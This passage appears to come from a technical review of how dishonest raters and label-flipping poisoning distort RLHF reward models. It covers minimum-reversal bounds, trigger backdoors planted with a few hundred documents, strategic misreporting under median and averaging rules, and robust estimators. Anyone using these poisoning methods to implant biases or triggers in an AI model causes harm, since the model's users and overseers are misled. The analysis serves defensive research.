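Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to look for this kind of bias. (A different Min wrote the vote-rigging study.) They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, after reversing either 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses or 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic ones. They then estimated how much each label raised the loss on a small set of carefully chosen comparisons without the bias.

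A false label had a worse score than an unaltered one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50. Other methods that score each label reached about 60 per cent. In the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels with the worst scores to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the 80 per cent figure dropped to 62.

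The study scored individual labels. An operator who keeps rater identities could detect biased raters better by averaging each rater's scores. Suppose scores are independent and normally distributed, with the separation Min, Lee and colleagues found for length, and half of a biased rater's labels are false. With 100 labels, that rater's average would be about six standard errors above the honest average. With 19 labels, as in PRISM, it would be only 2.6 standard errors above, and six or seven of 1,390 honest raters would score at least as high by chance. A rater who sincerely prefers long responses would also have a high average.

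Good detection doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size. Min, Lee and colleagues replaced the inverse of H with an approximation whose worst-case error grows with the size of the network, and they couldn't compare it with exact influence calculations on a model this large. In the earlier tests on a small network for handwritten digits, influence estimates didn't correlate significantly with retraining results.

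### Labels selected for their effect

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, selecting the labels nearly doubled the change in the reward model's preference for length. A rater who is assigned pairs can't select from the whole pool, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what such a rater could do.

It is unclear which labels matter most. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or on those with the largest. Reversing the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while reversing the largest-gap pairs left it largely intact. In a fixed-feature fit, reversing the largest-gap pairs would do more damage. Suppose pairs differ in one normally distributed feature and raters always pick the response with more of it. The 30 per cent of pairs with the largest differences account for 58 per cent of the right side of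 the matching condition, so reversing them would make the fitted weight negative. Reversing the 30 per cent with the smallest differences would reduce the right side by only 14 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' results agree with the fixed-feature calculation. Safety accuracy fell by 1.0 point when their selected reversals avoided pairs with large reward gaps, compared with 4.2 points without that restriction. They reversed far fewer labels than Wu and targeted response length, which may explain why their results conflict with Wu's. Neither pattern can be relied on without a test on one's own data.

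In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few label reversals could produce a given reward, and therefore a given trained policy. Their attacker is an annotator who sees the whole dataset and can change any label but not the responses. The main analysis assumes fixed features, an exact fit to the expected loss, and labels that can take fractional values, as if many people had answered each question.

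The idea follows from the matching condition. Let d be the list of changes to the labels, with one entry for each of N pairs. The fitted reward depends only on the sum of each change times its feature difference x, so two lists with the same sum have the same effect. Now let Pd be the part of d that affects this sum. (In geometric terms, P projects d onto the space spanned by the n features.) Kusaka and colleagues prove that

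minimum number of reversals ≥ (sum of the squared entries of Pd) / (largest absolute entry of Pd).

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs with 1,000 random features, and 10,000 labels are reversed at random. The projection of d has a squared length of about 100, which is 1 per cent of that of d, and its largest entry is about 0.14. Producing the same reward therefore takes at least about 700 reversals. In simulations, the minimum fell between this bound and three or four times the bound. Far fewer than 10,000 reversals are enough because random reversals mostly cancel one another.

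Fewer reversals can be saved when they already push in one direction. Kusaka and colleagues started from the 5 per cent of comparisons that Wang and colleagues had selected, and trained language models with about 4 to 13 billion parameters using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Dataset | Pairs | Fewer reversals needed | Increase in answer length before | Increase after |
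|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% | 25–44% | 29–40% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% | 55–163% | 27–127% |

On HH-RLHF, between 3.5 and 4.0 per cent of the labels were enough to lengthen the answers, though not by as much as the full 5 per cent did. On a third dataset, with 3,820 pairs, the number of labels needed did not fall because the models had more features than training pairs.

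With fixed features, adding more never lowers the minimum number of reversals. The earlier finding that the number of features doesn't matter still holds for a rater who always favours one direction, because that rater isn't searching for redundant labels to leave alone. When the network learns its features, several rewards may fit equally well, and the result depends on the starting point and the training method. Kusaka and colleagues derive a worst-case bound but consider it probably too pessimistic. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also analyses reversed labels in DPO, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation.

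### When one rater dominates a topic

A rater's overall share of comparisons can be a poor guide to their effect on a rare topic. Suppose a rater supplies 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons (1 per cent), including 150 of the 200 about tax law (75 per cent). If tax law has its own weight in the reward and the other raters are evenly split, this rater can shift that weight by 1.95 by always picking the same side. With only 1 per cent of the tax law comparisons, the rater would shift it by 0.02.

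This can happen by chance even when raters get random pairs. If only ten pairs in the pool show some feature, a rater with a 1 per cent share has about a one in ten chance of labelling at least one of them, and so of having a local share of 10 per cent or more. It is more likely when developers send medical questions to doctors, or Welsh questions to the few raters who read Welsh.

Wang and colleagues tested a concentrated bias by reversing labels only on questions that began with "How". These made up less than a quarter of the data, so reversing 5 per cent of all labels meant reversing more than a fifth of the labels on those questions.

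| Labels reversed | Longer response scores higher: "How" questions | Longer response scores higher: others | Safety accuracy: "How" questions | Safety accuracy: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| Random | 58.6% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 70.1% |
| Selected | 64.8% | 44.3% | 60.2% | 70.1% |

The reward model learned to favour longer answers on "How" questions and hardly changed elsewhere. The clean results imply that just under a fifth of the test pairs were "How" questions, so safety accuracy on the whole test set would have fallen by less than two points even in the selected version. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) reversed between 25 and 100 per cent of the labels on targeted examples. Two smaller reward models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, lost accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set and performed worst when all the targeted labels were reversed.

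### Fraction or absolute number

More honest data protect a model when they contradict the false answers. If honest and misreporting raters both label pairs that differ in length, the fitted weight on length depends on the share of those labels each group supplies. But if a feature appears only in the misreporting rater's examples, that rater supplies all the labels for it, and honest comparisons elsewhere do little to reduce the feature's weight.

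An unregularized fit would then give the feature an infinite weight, so the actual weight depends on how much training it gets. Suppose each false answer moves the weight by 0.02 times that answer's residual. The weight then depends on the number of false answers rather than their fraction of the pool. Starting from zero, 100 false answers raise it to about 0.8 and 250 raise it to about 1.5, whether the rest of the pool holds ten thousand comparisons or a million.

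The best evidence on how many altered examples an attack needs comes from experiments with a trigger, a cue that appears only in those examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of altered examples again mattered more than their fraction. More altered examples were needed when many fell into the same training step, which suggests that the number of steps containing them matters.

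In earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that in one setting it took at least 100 altered examples to produce an effect. The model misclassified 71.6 per cent of the targeted inputs with 200 altered examples and 77.6 per cent with 400, so the effect was levelling off.

Unlike these experiments, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used preference labels, though it altered responses as well as labels. It trained 22 language models with DPO and measured how often each mentioned a chosen name after a trigger. Altering 3 per cent of HH-RLHF raised this rate by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, while in the Yi-1.5 family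 it fell from 2.3 points at 6 billion to 0.7 at 9 billion.

For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the fraction of altered examples from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly. Each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency by between 1.8 and 6.2, so the growth was faster than proportional. It has to level off, because one of the fitted lines passes 100 per cent at a fraction of 2.7 per cent. The idealized policy formula would produce such a curve if the reward shifted in proportion to the number of altered examples, since each equal increase in reward multiplies the odds of a response by the same factor. But the dataset had a fixed size, so the fraction and the number rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

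The same fraction of false preferences can also have very different effects. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which altering 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to implant a trigger through DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the pairs carried a false preference, and two models learned it on nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, however, one model behaved as the attacker intended 30 per cent of the time and the other only 7 per cent, so fitting false labels almost perfectly need not change a model's behaviour much.

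None of these experiments varied the size of the preference pool and the number of consistently false labels separately. Therefore, only the theory and experiments with other kinds of training data support the claim that the fraction of false labels matters for features that honest raters also judge, while their number matters for features honest raters never see.

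## Fitting raters separately or limiting their weight

The share curves so far all come from pooling the answers before fitting. A developer who knows which rater gave each answer can instead fit a separate reward to each rater and then combine the rewards, which changes the effect of a given lie.

### Averaging separate fits

Suppose k equally active raters each get their own weights, estimated from plenty of comparisons, and the developer averages the k sets. If one rater's true weights are θ* but their answers imply θ̃, the average moves from the truthful baseline by

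shift = (θ̃ − θ*)/k.

The rater's share is 1/k, so the shift is proportional to both that share and the size of the misreport, whatever the other raters prefer. If ten raters are all indifferent between two responses, one who claims a gap of 1 moves the average by 0.1, and one who claims a gap of 100 moves it by 10. In a pooled fit, the same rater could move the gap by at most 0.201.

The only limit on a rater's influence is the maximum length the developer allows for a weight vector, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call B. Estimates often reach this limit. If a rater always picks the response with more of some feature, their separate estimate would be infinite without it, so their influence depends entirely on B.

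Averaging the raters' separate estimates can still be more robust than pooling when the other raters strongly prefer one option. If nine raters each have a gap of −4.6, meaning that they pick A once in a hundred times, adding a tenth who claims a gap of 10 raises the average by 1.46 and the pooled estimate by 2.49.

### A claim about a feature nobody wants

Kleine Buening and colleagues judge a lie by how much it increases the rater's utility, which is the average reward, under the rater's true weights, of what the trained system does. A lie that changes the estimated reward but not the system's behaviour therefore gains the rater nothing. A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by lying, and approximately strategyproof if it limits the expected gain to a small, stated amount.

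Their Proposition 3.4 concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, which fits each rater's reward separately and picks the policy with the highest total after an allowance for estimation error. The allowance disappears with unlimited data.

The proof uses an example with three features, which can be called clarity, rhyme and emoji. There are 11 raters, and B is 10. Ten raters give clarity a weight of 1 and the other features a weight of 0. The eleventh gives rhyme a weight of 1 and emoji a weight of 0. Response a has almost one unit of clarity and nothing else. Response b has 0.01 units of rhyme and almost one unit of emoji, and its emoji value is slightly higher than a's clarity value.

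If everyone is truthful, the method picks a, which gives the ten raters a total utility of about 10 and the eleventh nothing. If the eleventh rater instead claims a weight of 10 on emoji and none on anything else, the reported total for b is slightly higher than for a, so the method picks b. The eleventh rater gains 0.01, while the other ten lose all their utility. Making the rhyme fainter brings the group's utility arbitrarily close to zero.

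Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper that a single strategic labeler can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare. Their proof covers separately fitted rewards but not the ordinary pooled Bradley–Terry fit.

### The same lie in a pooled fit

To compare the two rules, suppose the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in a single feature, and every rater labels the same mix of pairs. On clarity, the ten raters pick the clearer response 73.1 per cent of the time and the liar picks it half the time, so the pooled rate is 71.0 per cent. On emoji, the ten raters split evenly and the liar nearly always picks the response with more, so the pooled rate is 54.5 per cent.

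| Rule | Weight on clarity | Weight on emoji | Response chosen | True total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate fits, all truthful | 0.91 | 0 | a | 10.0 |
| Average of separate fits, one lie | 0.91 | 0.91 | b | 0.01 |
| Pooled fit, one lie | 0.90 | 0.18 | a | 10.0 |

The exaggeration fails because the pooled emoji weight is already close to its ceiling at 0.18, which is what averaging would give for a claim of 2. The rater could also pick the less clear response every time, but this would lower the clarity weight only to 0.68. Even with both lies, the rater would need nearly 19 per cent of the pool to get b chosen.

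This case shows that Proposition 3.4 can't simply be carried over to pooled fits, but not that pooled fits are safe. In the earlier example with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), one lie succeeded under both rules. Small shifts can also add up. If b exceeded a by a full unit on each of five features that nobody wanted, a rater who always picked the response with more of each would add about 0.18 per feature. The total of 0.91 would narrowly exceed the clarity weight of 0.90.

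Pooling also discounts strong preferences that are real. Suppose the ten raters give clarity a weight of only 0.5, while the eleventh sincerely gives emoji a weight of 10. Response b now has about twice the total utility of a, so averaging picks b, but the pooled fit picks a because its weights are 0.45 for clarity and 0.18 for emoji.

### The median of separate fits

Switching objectives doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater. In their example, a rater whose utility is 1/2 for one response and 3/4 for another gets the second one selected by pretending that the first is worthless to them.

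Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof method can do well in every case. They turn any such method into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a rule that nobody can manipulate and that can choose among at least three alternatives must always pick one particular voter's favorite. Suppose there are k raters, and that voter slightly prefers response A to response B, while everyone else likes B best and considers A worthless. Choosing A gives a total utility of about 1, while B would give nearly k. In the worst case, the method therefore does k times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited data. They extend the result to methods that choose at random.

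To do better, they add an assumption and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights separately by maximum likelihood.
2. Put a confidence region around each fit.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of values in those regions.
4. Choose the policy whose worst-case value over all these medians is highest.

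In the emoji example, ten raters report a weight of 0 on emoji and one reports 10, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. The median weight on clarity is 1, and the method picks *a*.

The added assumption is that the available policies span a hyperrectangle, so a policy can set each feature's average level anywhere in its range, independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, according to the sign of its median weight. This amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating, because those in the minority can't change the sign of the median and those in the majority already get the outcome they want.

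Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar structure by a different argument. When raters always pick what they prefer, pooled fitting approaches a strategyproof rule known as voting by issues. They describe this as complementary to the finding that raters who choose with some randomness can manipulate the result.

Without the hyperrectangle assumption, the size of each median matters, so a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a system must choose between a warm response and a detailed one. Three raters give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 3, and detail weights of 3, 1 and 2.5, respectively. The medians are 2 for warmth and 2.5 for detail, so the system picks the detailed response. The second rater prefers the warm one and claims a warmth weight of 10. This raises the median for warmth to 3, so the system switches to the warm response, and total utility falls from 6.5 to 6. Such trade-offs are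 probably common in language models, since a response can't be both very short and very thorough.

Even with the hyperrectangle, a rater can gain a little by exaggerating, because the estimates are noisy. Suppose a policy can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and the rater with the deciding vote gives it a true weight of 0.15. With 100 nearly even comparisons, the standard error is about 0.2, so the truthful estimate has the wrong sign 23 per cent of the time. Exaggerating prevents this mistake and gains the rater about 0.07 on average, ignoring the confidence regions. That is close to the maximum gain for any true weight, and quadrupling the comparisons halves that maximum.

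Theorem 4.1 shows that, in general, the gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor κ is large when a rater's pairs give little information about some direction that a policy could take. The rater can't influence κ, which depends on the pairs and not on the answers.

The guarantee requires a lot of data from each person. With d = 15 features and the roughly n = 19 pairs per participant in PRISM, √(d/n) is about 0.89. The proof's constant also grows roughly as e^(LB), where L limits the length of the feature vectors. With L = 1 and B = 10, e^(LB) is about 22,000.

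Using the median also loses some welfare when every rater is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this loss by a term of order √(d/k), which shrinks with more raters, plus one of order k√(d/n), which shrinks with more data per rater. The √(d/k) term relies on a lemma that the median and the average of raters' weights converge as the number of raters grows. This is true for symmetric distributions of weights, but the lemma as stated also covers skewed distributions, for which it is false. Suppose one rater in ten gives a feature a weight of 5 and the others give it −0.1. The average is 0.41 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are, so the policy minimizes a feature that would have raised total welfare.

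### Discounting suspect answers

Other methods keep the pooled fit but reduce the effect of answers that look wrong. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons, including their features. They first filter out extreme features. They then use trimmed maximum likelihood, which drops the fraction ε of comparisons that are least probable under the current fit, refits, and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

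Trimming unlikely answers also removes some honest ones, because honest Bradley–Terry raters sometimes give unlikely answers. The table shows trimming applied to two responses, A and B, when one rater supplies 10 per cent of the pool and always picks A. The trimmed fit drops 10 per cent of the pool and sets no limit on the gap between the two estimated rewards.

| Honest win rate for A | Honest gap | Ordinary fit with the rater | Trimmed fit with the rater | Trimmed fit if everyone is honest |
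|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.201 | 0.452 | 0.223 or −0.223 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.575 | 0.901 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.10 | −4.60 | −∞ |

Trimming makes the error worse in the close contests. When the honest win rate is 0.60, it discards 10 of the 36 honest picks of B in every 100 comparisons and keeps all the false picks of A. When honest raters almost never pick A, trimming removes the entire shift of 2.49, but only if the operator trims the right fraction. Trimming 10 per cent of an honest pool in that case removes every pick of A.

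Mandal and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every direction well, the error in the weights is at most a constant times ε·exp(√log(1/ε)). This bound shrinks slightly more slowly than ε, so a tenfold cut in ε from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers it about sixfold. With weaker coverage, they can guarantee only that the fitted reward explains the data nearly as well as the true one. Their bounds on the policy's loss are then of order √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on the assumptions. A hundredfold cut in ε lowers the first bound about tenfold and the second about threefold. They tested the methods only in preliminary simulations of a large grid world.

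*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction to the reward gap in each comparison to account for surprising answers. A penalty λ on the size of each correction keeps most of them at zero. As a result, any answer with a residual above λ counts as if its residual were λ.

The cap helps most when the honest raters agree. If they never pick A and a rater with a 10 per cent share always does, a cap of 0.1 lowers the fitted gap from −2.2 to −4.5, closer to the minus infinity that the honest raters alone would give. In a close contest, the cap can increase the misreporting rater's effect, as trimming does. With an honest win rate of 0.60 and a cap of 0.5, the same rater shifts the gap by 0.245, up from 0.170 in the ordinary fit.

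Bukharin and colleagues found that their method beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks with three kinds of label error. It also beat standard DPO on dialogue and summarization with Llama-2 7B, as judged by Claude 3. They bound the squared error of the reward by a constant times s/n, plus the usual sampling error, where s is the number of corrupted labels among n. This bound shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, which excludes a rater who corrupts a fixed share of the labels. The theorem also doesn't show an advantage over ordinary fitting, because it sets the penalty weight λ to 1/n with an average loss. At that setting, any nonzero correction raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so every correction is zero and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards.

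*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses the fact that, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for all pairs of responses form a matrix with a simple pattern (its rank is at most 2), so a few corrupted entries stand out. Its guarantee for a Bradley–Terry matrix requires each response to have fewer than n/1,024 corrupted pairs, where n is the number of responses, so tolerating even one corrupted pair per response requires more than 1,024 responses. A misreporting rater who labels the same mix of pairs as everyone else alters every entry slightly, which breaks the assumption that corruption is sparse.

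### The error no estimator can avoid

If an estimator sees only the pooled answers, more data or a better algorithm can't eliminate the error. In the earlier pool, where A wins 64 per cent of comparisons and one rater with a 10 per cent share may have lied in either direction, the honest gap could be anywhere from 0.405 to 0.901. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.653, which is off by at most 0.248. The ordinary fit of 0.575 could be off by as much as 0.326, so even the best estimator reduces the worst-case error by only about a quarter.

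The same argument works with many features. A rater can choose answers that make the pool look exactly like an honest pool with a slightly different reward, as long as no win rate has to move by more than the rater's share allows. The operator then can't tell which reward is true.

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error in estimating the mean of any bounded quantity, such as a win rate. When each of n answers has the same probability ε of being corrupted, the squared error is at least of order 1/n + ε². More data shrinks the 1/n term but not the ε² term. Mandal and colleagues' bound under good coverage therefore has close to the best possible dependence on ε.

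Chaudhuri and colleagues mainly study sources with different, known corruption rates. They show that discarding every source whose rate is above some threshold is optimal, up to a constant factor. Suppose trusted raters supply 10,000 answers at a corruption rate of 1 per cent, and a crowd supplies 90,000 at 10 per cent. Using only the trusted answers gives a squared error of order 0.0002. Using all the answers, and guarding against the crowd's 10 per cent rate, gives about 0.01.

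Developers usually have to estimate reliability from past answers, which creates a new incentive to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that Hedge, a standard scheme that reduces a worker's weight exponentially with their past squared errors, is not truthful. The usual truthful alternative is to take the median of the workers' reports, but this gives no extra weight to the most accurate worker. Its average loss relative to that worker therefore never vanishes, even if everyone is honest.

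### Using each rater's whole record

The lower bound for pooled answers no longer applies when an operator can link all of a rater's answers. Suppose honest raters split evenly and each rater answers 400 comparisons. An honest rater picks A about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10, so a rater who picks A every time is easy to spot. To stay within two standard deviations, a liar can pick A at most 220 times, which reduces the shift to a tenth of its full size. With 19 answers per rater, the same limit lets a liar keep slightly under half of the full shift.

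Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that malicious voters can collude and know the true strengths, the honest votes and the algorithm. For each item, a random group of voters compares it with all its assigned opponents. For every way of splitting those opponents into two sets, the algorithm looks for voters whose combined answers are far from the group's median, and it removes voters when too many are outliers on the same split. If fewer than half of the voters are malicious, the error in the estimated strengths shrinks to zero as the number of opponents and the number of voters per pair grow suitably. If half or more are malicious, no algorithm can reliably recover the strengths in every case.

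This result is much stronger than the bounds for pooled answers, but it assumes that all honest voters share the same scores and differ only by chance.

### Sincere minorities

Raters often disagree sincerely, and any method that discounts unusual answers may suppress a minority's real preferences. In the trimming example with p = 0.01, if the rater who always picks A really does prefer it, trimming removes that preference as completely as it would remove a lie. The papers' definitions add to this concern, because Mandal and colleagues count human subjectivity as a source of noise, and Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels.

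Discarding unusual but valid data can also make an estimate less robust, because the remaining outliers gain influence. Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, warn of this in methods that give less weight to observations with extreme features. In a reward model, such methods might give too little weight to the few comparisons on a specialist topic.

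One reply is to remove voters only when their answers distort the result. Datar and colleagues tie their filter to the ranking calculation for this reason, so it keeps voters whose odd answers do little harm and whose other answers are useful. The filter does not protect a minority whose views would change the ranking.

An operator can also cap each rater's share without examining their answers or judging who is honest. Capping a rater who supplied 9 per cent of the comparisons at 1 per cent reduces the effect of that rater's lies and sincere opinions alike. However, someone with several accounts can evade the cap.

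A more ambitious approach is to train a system that represents disagreement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a policy that reflects each group's share of the population, so a small group keeps some influence instead of being treated as an error. The method isn't fully strategyproof, but the paper bounds how much a group can gain by misreporting in an equilibrium where all groups act strategically. If a group cares only about how often the system picks its top choice, its best strategy in that equilibrium is to report that choice truthfully.

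The remaining option is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. Rawat points to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which set payments so that people do best by reporting subjective opinions truthfully, even when nobody can check the answers. The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answers and their predictions of others' answers, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so even a minority opinion can earn a good payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A payment would also have to exceed whatever the rater hopes to gain by changing the model.
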